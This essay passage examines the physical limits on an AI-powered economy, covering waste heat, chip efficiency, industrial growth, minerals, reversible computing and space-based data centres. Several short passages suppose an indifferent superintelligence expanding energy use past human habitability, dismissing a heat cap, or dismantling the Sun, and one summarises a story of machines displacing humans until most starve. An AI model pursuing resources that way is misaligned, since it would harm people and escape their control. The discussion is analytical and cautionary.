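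| Warming | Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | 1% | 60 | 140 | 6 |
| 6 °C | 9% | 510 | 210 | 9 |
| 12 °C | 18% | 1,050 | 235 | 10 |
| 42 °C | 72% | 4,300 | 280 | 12 |

Balbi and Lingam cite models in which rapid warming of about 6 °C is enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, the planet could start to lose its water to space.

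The real warming would probably be greater at each level of energy use, because the formula leaves out the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. If the climate responded to waste heat as it does to carbon dioxide, the first row would show nearly 2 °C. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations for the United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

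These errors matter less when growth is fast. Going from 6 °C of warming to 42 °C takes about three more doublings of energy use, so even a large mistake about what life can tolerate changes the date by a few doublings at most. Balbi and Lingam conclude that energy use growing by 1% a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko made a similar calculation in 1969. He expected heat from human energy use to rival the Sun's in less than 200 years if growth continued at the rate of the time.

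*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) predicts that heat will be the main bottleneck for AI within decades. Data centres used an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025. To reach the 1% level on their own, they would have to use about 22,000 times as much, which would take more than 60 years at 2025's growth rate of 17%. The prediction is therefore plausible only if growth stays very fast for many decades or speeds up.

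Zhu and Zhu also hope that AI will offset some of its heat by reducing waste in the rest of the economy, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. Such savings can't exceed the 20 terawatts that humanity uses now, which is a sixtieth of the 1% level. Zhu and Zhu expect a self-expanding AI economy to outgrow these savings.

### Solar panels and sunshades

Energy sources differ in how much heat they add to the Earth. Fossil fuels, fission and fusion all release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar power beamed down from orbit also adds heat, because it comes from sunlight that would have missed the planet. Sunlight that reaches the ground would mostly have become heat there anyway, so Zhu and Zhu call solar power thermodynamically safe.

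Balbi and Lingam are more cautious, because solar panels are darker than most of the ground they cover. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on a place that would normally reflect 30 of them. A perfectly black panel absorbs all 100, so the Earth keeps an extra 30 units of heat. If the panel turned all the light into electricity, each unit of electricity would add only 0.3 units of heat.

A good real panel turns about a quarter of the light into electricity. For every 100 units of sunlight, it would supply 25 units of electricity and add 30 units of heat to the planet. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds 75 units of heat for the same 25 units of electricity. The 30-unit figure for solar is on the high side, since clouds account for much of the Earth's 30% reflectivity. Panels on dark ocean would add far less heat than panels on bright desert.

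An economy could also offset its own heat by reducing the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air, shades in space and even moving the Earth to a wider orbit. A shade that blocked 10% of sunlight would let a fusion-powered economy release 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 600 times present energy use, without raising the average temperature. Plants would lose a tenth of their light, and rainfall would probably change. An economy that ran on solar power would gain less, because its panels would also get less light.

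A shade that blocked all sunlight would allow about 6,000 times as much energy use as now at today's average temperature, but crops would have to grow under lamps. The most energy an economy can use while keeping the Earth habitable therefore depends partly on what its members are willing to build.

### From energy to compute

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from the physicist Damon Binder's 2026 series of essays on how fast an automated economy could grow, estimates that a current server with eight AI chips performs about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at low precision and draws about 12 kilowatts. That is 2.5 × 10¹² operations per joule. Chips are often idle and some work needs higher precision, so 10¹² operations per joule is a reasonable round figure.

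At that rate, 10¹⁵ watts, slightly less than the 1% level, would support 10²⁷ FLOP/s, about 50,000 times the capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it would reach that level in about ten years. This assumes that computers use all the power, leaving none for mines, factories or people.

The human brain runs on 20 watts. Binder's central estimate is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match it, which would make the brain about 20 times as efficient as the server. A machine that matched one brain would then need 400 watts, and 10¹⁵ watts could run 2.5 trillion of them, about 300 for every person alive. Hardware as efficient as the brain could run 50 trillion. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000, so these totals could be too high or too low by a factor of about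 100.

Energy no longer looks likely to prevent superintelligence. On Binder's central estimate, the equivalent of a million brains would draw 400 megawatts, less than half of what the largest AI data centre already supplies to its hardware. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, expected a superintelligence to need orders of magnitude more energy than industrialised nations have, because it would have to outperform a large population of brains while running on chips far less efficient than any brain. They could still be right if matching a brain takes many thousands of times more computation than Binder assumes.

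### The Landauer limit

Better chips would do more with the same energy, up to a point. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k T ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Before the erasure the bit could be a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it is always a 0. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow that loss of disorder unless the surroundings gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat.

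At room temperature (300 kelvin), erasing a bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Binder's server uses 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, enough to erase about 140 million bits at that limit. A conventional chip erases many bits per operation. If it erased 1,000, chips could become about 140,000 times as efficient before reaching the limit, and 10¹⁵ watts would support about 3 × 10³² FLOP/s. Real chips would probably fall well short of that, because erasing bits quickly and reliably takes extra energy. Reversible computing, which avoids most erasures, could in principle go further.

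At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 100 times lower than at room temperature, about 300 kelvin. A computer on Earth couldn't benefit from this because it would need a refrigerator to stay that cold, and moving one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300 kelvin takes at least 99 joules of work. The computer and refrigerator would together release at least 100 joules into their surroundings, as much as the same erasures would release at room temperature. Running a computer cold saves energy only if it can radiate its heat directly into cold surroundings.

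A 140,000-fold gain is about 17 doublings, while energy use can double only six times before it reaches the 1% level. An AI that mainly wanted to compute would therefore have much more room to grow through better chips than through more power stations. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* predicts that progress in both chip technology and chip production will eventually level off, and may slow down well before the physical limits.

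Heavy industry has much less room to improve. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder compares the energy that factories use to make materials with the minimum that chemistry allows. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. A superintelligence might cut the energy used per calculation by a factor of 100,000, but it could hardly do better than halve the energy needed to make a tonne of new aluminium. An AI that wanted to build things would therefore run into energy limits much sooner than one that wanted to think.

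### How fast could industry grow?

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to annual growth at best. Binder contrasts this with the much faster growth expected by people closer to AI development, such as the researcher Carl Shulman. Binder's estimate starts from US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots and computers replace all human labour, every other technology stays the same, and as much output as possible goes into making more factories and machines.

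The economy in this model doubles about once a year, or about every two years if its owners consume part of the output. The cost of replacing workers hardly affects this, because a $30,000 robot that does $260,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in six weeks, and a server that replaces over a hundred workers does so in about a week. Growth depends mainly on how quickly steel mills, machine shops and power plants can produce more of themselves.

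If energy use grew as fast as output, the economy would reach the 1% heat level in six years if output doubled every year, or in 12 years if it doubled every two. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder's shorter version of the case in AI Frontiers, also projects that physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

Energy supply is the tightest constraint in this economy. Fossil fuels would allow the fastest growth with present technology, but building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. An all-electric economy that ran on today's solar panels could double no faster than about every 17 months, even if it reinvested everything, because each panel takes about a year to produce as much energy as was used to make it.

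Binder therefore asks how quickly a better solar industry could copy itself. If a panel took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 a day, it would need ten days to produce the energy used to make it, which would limit how fast the industry could grow. His design is a thin plastic film with two light-absorbing layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, rolled out over the ground like the sheets farmers use to suppress weeds. It would last a year instead of 25, because an industry that doubles within weeks gains little from durable equipment.

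With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the whole system would repay the energy used to build it in about ten days. Including the factories that make it and delays in construction and transport, Binder estimates a doubling time of ten days to a month. He estimates that covering all land with such panels would provide 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, about four times what ordinary solar farms would yield. His figure is higher because he assumes more efficient panels and no gaps between them. At these growth rates, an industry that matched humanity's present energy use could cover all land in three to nine months.

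Nobody has built the design behind these figures. One of its materials has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and Binder used an AI model to help design the system and estimate the size of the factories. His claim also covers only energy. Robots and chips need longer supply chains than plastic film does, and he thinks they could hold growth back more. In his model of the present economy, making all energy free would shorten the fastest doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half.

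Some people expect even faster growth. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay by researchers at Forethought, uses living things as a guide to suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. A reader replied that this underrates a superintelligence, which could design biological robots that grow quickly and then build ordinary mines and factories. Binder notes that some algae double every few hours but can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Any machine that did those jobs would still need batteries and cables.

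### Reasons to expect slower growth

One reader of Binder's first essay thinks advanced chips would be the bottleneck, because their factories are very complex and take years to build. Binder answers that chips make up a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so it could build more chip factories in advance. He admits his data might hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry. The chip and memory shortages of 2026 support the reader's view, though only in the short run.

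Another reader asks who would buy all these goods, since no one needs a new car every other day. This is a good objection to growth that serves human consumers, but a weaker one if rival states are racing to build weapons or if an AI with an unlimited goal owns the economy.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that physical limits rule out explosive growth, partly because people respond to better efficiency by using more energy in total. But a limit of 60 times present energy use leaves room for about six doublings, which explosive growth could go through in a few years. Physical limits would therefore end explosive growth soon after it began, but they wouldn't prevent it.

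Binder's calculations also show only what is possible. The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum added that the calculations "say very little about its likelihood." Governments might refuse permits, investors might hesitate, and AI might fail to replace some kinds of work for decades. Binder agrees that standard forecasts could be right, but he thinks this would be because full automation didn't happen, not because physics prevented fast growth after it did.

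### The limit for people and the limit for machines

The 1% heat level matters because warming harms people, crops and ecosystems. Machines could tolerate much more warming. If the atmosphere stayed as it is now, Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that the average surface temperature would reach 100 °C when technology released about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is about 11,000 times present energy use and seven or eight doublings beyond the 1% level.

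Hot oceans would add water vapour to the atmosphere, making it harder for the planet to shed heat. Machines would therefore reach 100 °C with less energy than this, unless they raised their radiators above most of the atmosphere. Ordinary silicon chips become unreliable somewhat above 100 °C. Machines that tolerate more heat couldn't use much more energy, because the temperature in kelvin has to rise by only 19% for the Earth to radiate twice as much heat.

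*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how machines might pass the human limit without wanting to hurt anyone. In its story, robots become the main producers and consumers, and people lose nearly all their economic and political power. Solar panels replace farms because they earn more, pollution poisons people without harming machines, and most of the remaining humans starve. The story is a warning, not a forecast, but waste heat could easily have the same effect as the pollution.

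A superintelligence that was indifferent to living things would have no reason of its own to stop at the 1% level. It might still stop before 100 °C, because every degree would make its chips harder to cool, and rising seas and stronger storms could damage its coastal factories. A single planner would keep adding power stations until the harm from another one outweighed its output, or until it could build the next one somewhere better than Earth.

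Many competing AIs might use more energy than suited even them, because the owner of a power station gets all the income from it but suffers only a tiny share of the warming it causes. The oceans would make this worse by absorbing heat and delaying much of the warming for years or decades. An economy that doubled its energy use every year could double it several more times before feeling the full effect of the first doubling.

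A law could prevent this by capping total heat and making companies buy permits to release it. As with permits for data centres, whoever owned these permits would collect a rent. At the 1% level, an equal share for each person would be about 150 kilowatts, or 60 times the average person's current energy use. People could live well by leasing most of their share to machines, if they could enforce the cap. An AI that didn't care about them and had nothing to fear from them would see the cap as wasting 99% of the energy it could use.

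## Is matter scarce?

An AI with all the energy it could use would still need material for its chips and power stations. People who call matter scarce may mean that particular elements, such as gallium, will run short, that an economy could run out of atoms of any kind, or that mass, which physics treats as a form of energy, ultimately limits what an agent can do. A gallium shortage could cause problems within years, but the limit set by mass would affect only an agent that could take stars apart.

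### Rare elements

Integrated circuits contained 12 elements in 1980 and later more than 60, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Metals*. Solar power relies on 15 critical minerals, while natural gas relies on only three, according to *Toward carbon neutrality*. The table shows roughly how common some important elements are in ordinary rock.

| Element | Typical use | Grams in a tonne of average crust |
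|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Chips, solar cells | 280,000 |
| Copper | Cables, motors | 60 |
| Neodymium | Magnets for motors | 40 |
| Gallium | High-power and high-frequency chips | 19 |
| Dysprosium | Magnets that have to work when hot | 5 |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, some chips | 1.5 |
| Silver | Contacts on solar cells | 0.08 |
| Tellurium | Thin-film solar cells | 0.001 |

Gallium is more common than lead, and neodymium is nearly as common as copper, but tellurium is rare. The top kilometre of the Earth's land contains about 4 × 10¹⁷ tonnes of rock, including perhaps 400 million tonnes of tellurium. Covering all land with today's thin-film tellurium solar panels would take about twice that much tellurium.

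Ordinary silicon panels over the same area would need about 50 billion tonnes of silicon, less than a millionth of what the rock contains. Their contacts would need about 300 million tonnes of silver, which would take about 12,000 years to mine at the present rate. Manufacturers would have to replace the silver with copper, as some have begun to do. An AI that wanted a great many solar panels would therefore not need to wait for tellurium.

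Several of these elements, like gallium, are by-products. Tellurium comes mainly from copper and lead production, and germanium from zinc and coal. The IEA points out that this makes their supply respond weakly to price, because companies don't open copper mines to get the traces of tellurium in them. Supply does respond somewhat, though. After China restricted gallium exports, companies announced new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, according to the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026).

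### Poorer ores need more energy

When miners exhaust the best ores, they turn to rock with less metal in it. According to *The Macroecology of Sustainability*, they have already needed more fossil fuel to keep up supplies of copper, nickel and iron as the richest deposits ran out.

In the extreme case, miners would run out of ore and have to extract copper from ordinary rock. An ore with 0.5% copper yields a tonne of metal from 200 tonnes of rock, but average crust yields a tonne from about 17,000. Grinding a tonne of rock takes roughly 20 kilowatt-hours, so the energy for grinding would rise from 4,000 to about 330,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne of copper. At the present rate of mining, about 23 million tonnes a year, grinding would use a quarter of the world's electricity. Chemical processing could take much more energy, because most of the copper in ordinary rock sits inside the crystals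 of other minerals rather than in separate grains.

The same rock would also supply other elements. It would yield about 300 kilograms of gallium for each tonne of copper, so the world would have thousands of times as much gallium as it now uses.

Physics doesn't require the separation to take nearly this much energy. The least work needed to collect one mole of a dilute element is about

W = R T ln(1/x)

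where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and x is the share of atoms that belong to the element. For copper in average crust, x is about 2 in 100,000, and the minimum comes to 0.4 gigajoules per tonne. Grinding takes about 1,200. The logarithm also makes the minimum rise slowly, so rock with a tenth as much copper would add only about 0.1 gigajoules per tonne. Breaking chemical bonds takes further energy, but poor rock is expensive mainly because miners have to crush so much of it. A superintelligence might find a way to dissolve the copper without crushing the rock, as some mines already do with suitable ores.

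### What a 1% share of output means

Minerals account for less than 1% of the value of world output. Some people infer that mineral scarcity hardly limits growth, and that mining asteroids for metals would do little for human welfare even if it were profitable.

A 1% share does mean that a slight increase in the supply of minerals is worth little. In a competitive economy, 1% more minerals would raise output by about 0.01%. The effect of a large change depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose output is

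Y = [0.01 M^ρ + 0.99 N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where M is minerals and N is everything else, both starting at one. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes M^0.01 × N^0.99.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output after losing 90% of minerals | Output with 100 times the minerals | Growth in output if everything except minerals grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Down 68% | Up 0.25% | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | Down 8% | Up 1% | 50-fold |
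| 1 | Down 2% | Up 5% | 95-fold |
| 2 | Down 1% | Up 19% | 98-fold |

If minerals have only poor substitutes, the argument holds for asteroids. A hundredfold increase in minerals would add at most 1% to output in the first two rows, because the economy would lack the other inputs to use them with. But poor substitutes also make a shortage much worse. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, an economy that multiplied its machines and workers by 100 without finding more minerals would only triple its output, and nearly all its income would then go to minerals. An AI economy might grow this way, so minerals' share of income today is a poor guide to such an economy.

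A shortage of a cheap material can already disrupt expensive production. In the United States, industries that rely on minerals produced $4.09 trillion of value in 2025, more than an eighth of the economy, according to the USGS. This figure overstates the danger, because a shortage of one mineral would not close all of those industries. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that conflict in the Middle East disrupted helium production in Qatar, which affected chipmakers. The conflict also cut exports of sulphur, a normally common and inexpensive material that countries need to make the acid used to extract copper, nickel and cobalt from ore.

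### How good are the substitutes?

Thomas Graedel and colleagues examined 62 metals and similar elements and found none with strong substitutes in all its uses, as Scientific American's *Elemental Urgency* reports. A dozen had poor substitutes or none in their main uses. The Conversation lists dysprosium, yttrium and rhodium among those without adequate substitutes. It adds that economists have long expected shortages to lead to substitutes, partly because users of cobalt and rhenium found ways around earlier shortages. Graedel, however, thinks metals are especially hard to replace.

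Whether an element has good substitutes often depends on what it is used for. Silicon or gallium arsenide can replace germanium in some electronics, according to the USGS, but the IEA finds few good alternatives to it in high-performance optical fibre.

These findings are good evidence about the short run, when a factory needs a replacement that fits the product it already makes. A superintelligence could also redesign the product. Dysprosium helps magnets keep their strength in hot motors, but engineers can build motors without permanent magnets if they accept extra weight or lower efficiency. The long-run elasticity could therefore be much higher for motors than for dysprosium in magnets. History offers some support for this. *The dynamism of metal extraction and use* notes that wars and cartels have interrupted metal supplies only briefly since the Industrial Revolution, though it also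 reports growing unease about the longer term.

### Recycling and waste

Using copper doesn't destroy it, so an economy could in principle reuse the same atoms forever. But most metal recycling is downcycling, which yields less pure metal for less demanding uses, according to *Sustainable metals*. Graedel explains in R&D World that rare metals in electronics are especially hard to recover because each device contains tiny amounts, tightly combined with other materials.

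Even perfect recycling couldn't supply all the metal a growing economy needs. According to *Supply security beyond mines and scrap recycling*, recycling old products can't close Europe's supply gap until demand stops growing. If metal use grows by 3% a year and products last 30 years, the products that wear out this year contain only 41% of the metal needed for new ones. If use doubles every year and products last five years, the figure is 3%. A fast-growing AI economy would get nearly all its metal from mines, and recycling would become important only once growth slowed.

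Manufacturers could also waste less. A machinist may start with a block of metal 20 times as heavy as the finished aircraft part. Forming the part directly in its final shape would save up to 95% of the metal, but after production doubled about four times, metal use would be back to its old level. Machine shops already send much of their scrap to be melted and reused, so less waste would save more energy than matter.

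### Would the Earth run out of atoms?

A builder that could use any atoms at hand would have plenty of matter. Humanity extracts about 100 billion tonnes of materials a year, including sand, fuel and crops. At that rate, using up the top kilometre of the Earth's land would take four million years.

If extraction doubled every year, the top kilometre of rock would last only about 22 years. But energy use could double only six times before waste heat reached 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, the level at which warming becomes serious. Turning rock into metal takes about 20 megajoules per kilogram, judging by aluminium. An economy that used all the power available at the 1% level for this would need about 200,000 years to process the top kilometre. Machines could work faster if they exceeded that level, but waste heat would still limit them long before they ran out of rock.

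### How much could one kilogram compute?

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, an article from 2000, worked out the greatest speed that physics might allow a computer with a mass of one kilogram. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If each such change counts as one logical operation, the computer can perform at most

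2E / (πħ)

operations per second. Lloyd takes E to be all the energy in the computer's mass, given by E = mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules for a kilogram. The limit is then about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise it, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly.

Lloyd's limits are no use as an engineering forecast, and he says "there is no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained". A computer at the limit would have to turn all its matter into energy. Its memory would be at over half a billion kelvin, and Lloyd compares the contents to a thermonuclear explosion. The computer would also make errors, and even at one error in ten billion operations, removing them would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun produces.

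The bound may not be strict either. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes theoretical systems whose clock speed can grow without limit relative to their energy. He concludes that a real bound would need further assumptions, such as limits on how densely a computer can store information and how fast it can send signals.

Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second if most of its atoms each stored one bit and the forces between electrons and nuclei were used to compute. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could together perform about 2 × 10²² operations per second.

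Such a machine would run out of power long before it ran out of matter. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature using the least energy possible, a kilogram of it would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 170 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At the 1% heat level, the Earth could run only about 40 milligrams of it.

### The Sun as a store of mass

Some people who write about superintelligence still expect it to want as much mass as possible, and to take the Sun apart to get it. They argue that computing capacity grows with mass, as in Lloyd's formula, and that an advanced computer could avoid most of the data erasures that use energy, so it would need mass much more than power. The Sun contains over 99.8% of the solar system's mass, and the next star is more than four light years away. Rival AIs would race to use it. A single planner might also hurry, because it could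 later turn one kind of machine into another but could never recover hydrogen the Sun had burned. In one version of the argument, at least half the Sun's mass is in machines within 10,000 years.

Lifting that much matter out of the Sun's gravity would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in tens of millions of years, though the Sun's own heat could supply about half. Finishing within 10,000 years would take more than a thousand times the Sun's present power. There would be enough fuel, since fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 3,000 kilograms away from the Sun. Building enough reactors and getting rid of their heat would be harder. The 10,000-year figure rests on a general expectation that a superintelligence would solve these problems.

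The Sun loses little of its mass by burning hydrogen. It gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which comes to 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over ten billion years, roughly its lifetime as an ordinary star. Dividing by c² gives a mass of 1.3 × 10²⁷ kilograms, or 0.07% of the Sun. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, get the same result and conclude that starlight wastes little if a civilisation can turn matter fully into energy.

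The Sun wastes a larger share of its usable energy if the AI can use only fusion. Turning hydrogen into helium releases just 0.7% of its mass as energy, so in ten billion years the Sun will use up about a seventh of the fusion energy in its hydrogen. That is still only one part in 70 billion each year. A planner that cared about total energy could wait 1,000 years before using the Sun's mass and lose almost nothing. Competition for the mass, or impatience to use it, is a much stronger reason to hurry.

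### Why free energy can be scarcer than mass

A computer has the same atoms after a calculation as before it, but it has used up free energy. The Earth sends almost exactly as much energy back into space as it receives from the Sun. The incoming light can do work because it comes from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin, while the Earth radiates heat at about 255 kelvin. Life and industry on Earth use up the free energy that this difference provides.

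Entropy is a measure of disorder. A hot rock beside a cold one has less entropy than two lukewarm rocks with the same total energy. A system's negentropy is the difference between the most entropy it could have and the entropy it has now, and every irreversible process uses some up. To keep computing, an AI needs somewhere to put entropy, such as a cold rock or the night sky. An AI on an iron planet with a uniform temperature, sealed off from everything colder, would have a vast amount of matter but couldn't use it to run an engine.

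### Reversible computing

Reversible computing would make a supply of free energy last longer by avoiding erasures. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, so information is lost. The Toffoli gate keeps that information. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. When the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, and running the gate again restores the original three bits.

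The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps can carry out any computation. The computer stores its intermediate results, copies the answer, then runs backwards to clear the intermediate results. This takes extra memory and time, but only setting up the input and recording the answer have to use up free energy. Lloyd describes the energy for each operation as borrowed from a battery and returned afterwards.

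About a dozen research programmes have made test chips on a related principle, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). Their circuits switch gradually and return most of the energy used in each switch to a special power supply. An only partly reversible design loses much of the benefit. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing such chips, a step that discards information in these circuits wastes the full energy of an ordinary switch, far more than the Landauer limit.

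Slower machines also waste less. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, note that in the most realistic models, friction per operation falls in proportion to the time the operation takes. An AI could therefore save energy by running more machines more slowly. If M machines each perform v operations per second and each operation wastes energy cv, they use power P = cMv². Their total speed is Mv, which equals

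√(P × M / c)

Doubling either the number of machines or the power raises total speed by 41%, and doubling both doubles it. Mass and power are then equally important, and their elasticity of substitution is exactly one. An AI with little matter would run its hardware fast and hot, while one with little power would spread its work over a lot of slow hardware.

Using more machines and running them more slowly saves energy only up to a point. If errors occur at a constant rate over time, a slower computer makes more of them per operation, and correcting each one means erasing a bit, which wastes energy. Once the machines run at the speed that minimises total waste, adding more saves nothing. *Slysh haloes* (2026), which proposes looking for alien computers by their faint waste heat, says that nobody can settle in advance whether mass or energy would limit a real civilisation.

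### Waiting for a colder universe

The least energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an advanced civilisation would save its energy for later. Radiation left over from the Big Bang now keeps empty space at about 3 kelvin. As the universe expands, this will fall to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in roughly 1.4 trillion years and then level off. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now, and the Earth's mass-energy alone could power more computation than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could today.

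This is the aestivation hypothesis, named after the sleep of some animals through hot summers. It would explain why we see no aliens, since early civilisations might have gathered their matter and gone to sleep. Such civilisations would need the patience to wait and enough coordination to stop any member from starting early. The full gain is also unlikely. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the background will reach in some 270 billion years, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. The gain by then would be about 300 million-fold. At 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, even a computer the size of a supercluster, a group of galaxy clusters, would take 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the entropy of one erased bit.

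Bennett and colleagues reply that the argument assumes a computer must send its entropy into the background radiation. The computer could instead put it into any object whose entropy is below its maximum. Each bit of that shortfall, called negentropy, can erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space. Suppose two blocks of rock, each of which takes 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin, start at 400 and 100 kelvin. A perfect heat engine running between them could power erasures and put the entropy into the cooler block until both reached 250 kelvin. The blocks would absorb the entropy from erasing about 5 × 10²⁵ bits, whether this happened now or in a trillion years.

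A rock at 300 kelvin with only space to cool it could support about 1,000 times as many bit erasures if space were at 0.003 kelvin instead of 3. A civilisation that used the temperature difference now, rather than waiting for space to cool, would miss nearly all of that gain. But Bennett and colleagues argue that it wouldn't face this choice until it controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it to one temperature. Until then, it would gain more by stopping waste, such as hot objects cooling into space without driving an engine.

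I find the rebuttal persuasive about thermodynamics, though both sides rely on simplified models of an expanding universe.

Bennett and colleagues themselves warn that the limited number of photons within reach could undermine both arguments. In their model, even matter with no free energy left would have a positive shadow price, because a civilisation could build insulated containers from it, trap some of today's background radiation inside, and use the contents later as a place to put entropy.

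## When would resources beyond Earth become valuable?

Nearly all of the Sun's light misses the Earth, and so far almost nobody has a use for it. Sunlight, matter or room beyond Earth becomes worth using once it costs less to reach and use than one more unit of the same resource on Earth. The comparison is with one more unit because the cheapest sources on Earth are already in use.

Suppose another kilowatt of power costs $1,500 a year on Earth and $2,000 in orbit. Nobody would build in orbit, so the sunlight there would be worth nothing, however abundant it was. If shortages raised the cost on Earth to $2,500, each kilowatt in orbit would save $500 a year. Cheaper rockets could also make orbit worthwhile by lowering the cost of power there.

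A resource's value also depends on where it is used. Copper sells for roughly $10 a kilogram, so an asteroid mine would have to extract it and deliver it to Earth for less than that. But for a builder already in orbit, a kilogram of asteroid iron replaces a kilogram launched from Earth, so it could be worth more than $1,000, even though iron costs less than a dollar a kilogram on the ground. Cheap rockets would make the iron easier to reach, but they would also reduce this value.

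Computing suits space well because its product weighs nothing. A satellite can run computers on sunlight, send the results down by laser or radio, and radiate most of its heat away from the planet. Engineers have long wanted to collect solar power in orbit, but have found it hard to send the power to Earth. Computers in orbit would avoid that problem by using the power there.

### Google's and SpaceX's plans

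*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Project Suncatcher, which would use fleets of satellites carrying solar panels and Google's AI chips (TPUs). The paper's example is a cluster of 81 satellites, two kilometres across and about 650 kilometres up. Neighbouring satellites would fly only 100 to 200 metres apart because their chips would exchange far more data than existing links between satellites can carry, and lasers can carry more over short distances.

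The satellites would follow the line between day and night, which would keep them in almost constant sunlight. A panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy a year as one at a middle latitude on Earth. Google put its first Suncatcher hardware on a SpaceX rocket on 1 October 2026, according to Clubic's French article *Data centers dans l'espace*.

SpaceX has a far larger plan, called Starmind. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, allowed the company to launch up to a million orbital data centres. They would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Each one's computing hardware would use an average of 175 kilowatts, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*,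 which draws on trade press reports. A million would therefore use 175 gigawatts, about three times the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025.

SpaceX has until November 2033 to put the first satellite in orbit and until November 2040 to finish. Elon Musk, who runs the company, expects to move much faster. In a podcast interview quoted in *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), he predicted that within about five years SpaceX would be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI hardware a year.

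### How cheap would launches have to be?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the cost of launching a kilowatt of solar capacity with the price of a kilowatt of power on the ground. A current Starlink internet satellite weighs about 575 kilograms, generates about 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. At $3,600 per kilogram, their figure for today's launch price, the launch costs about $14,700 per kilowatt per year when spread over those five years. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost about $810.

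American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of power. By the same arithmetic, the cost of launching would match the most expensive ground power at about $740 per kilogram and the cheapest at about $140. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say it isn't a full economic analysis.

SpaceX's launch price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. If this continues, the price could fall below $200 per kilogram by about 2035, after some 1,800 flights of Starship, the company's largest rocket. That would take about 180 flights a year, but according to Clubic, Starship has never flown more than five times in one year.

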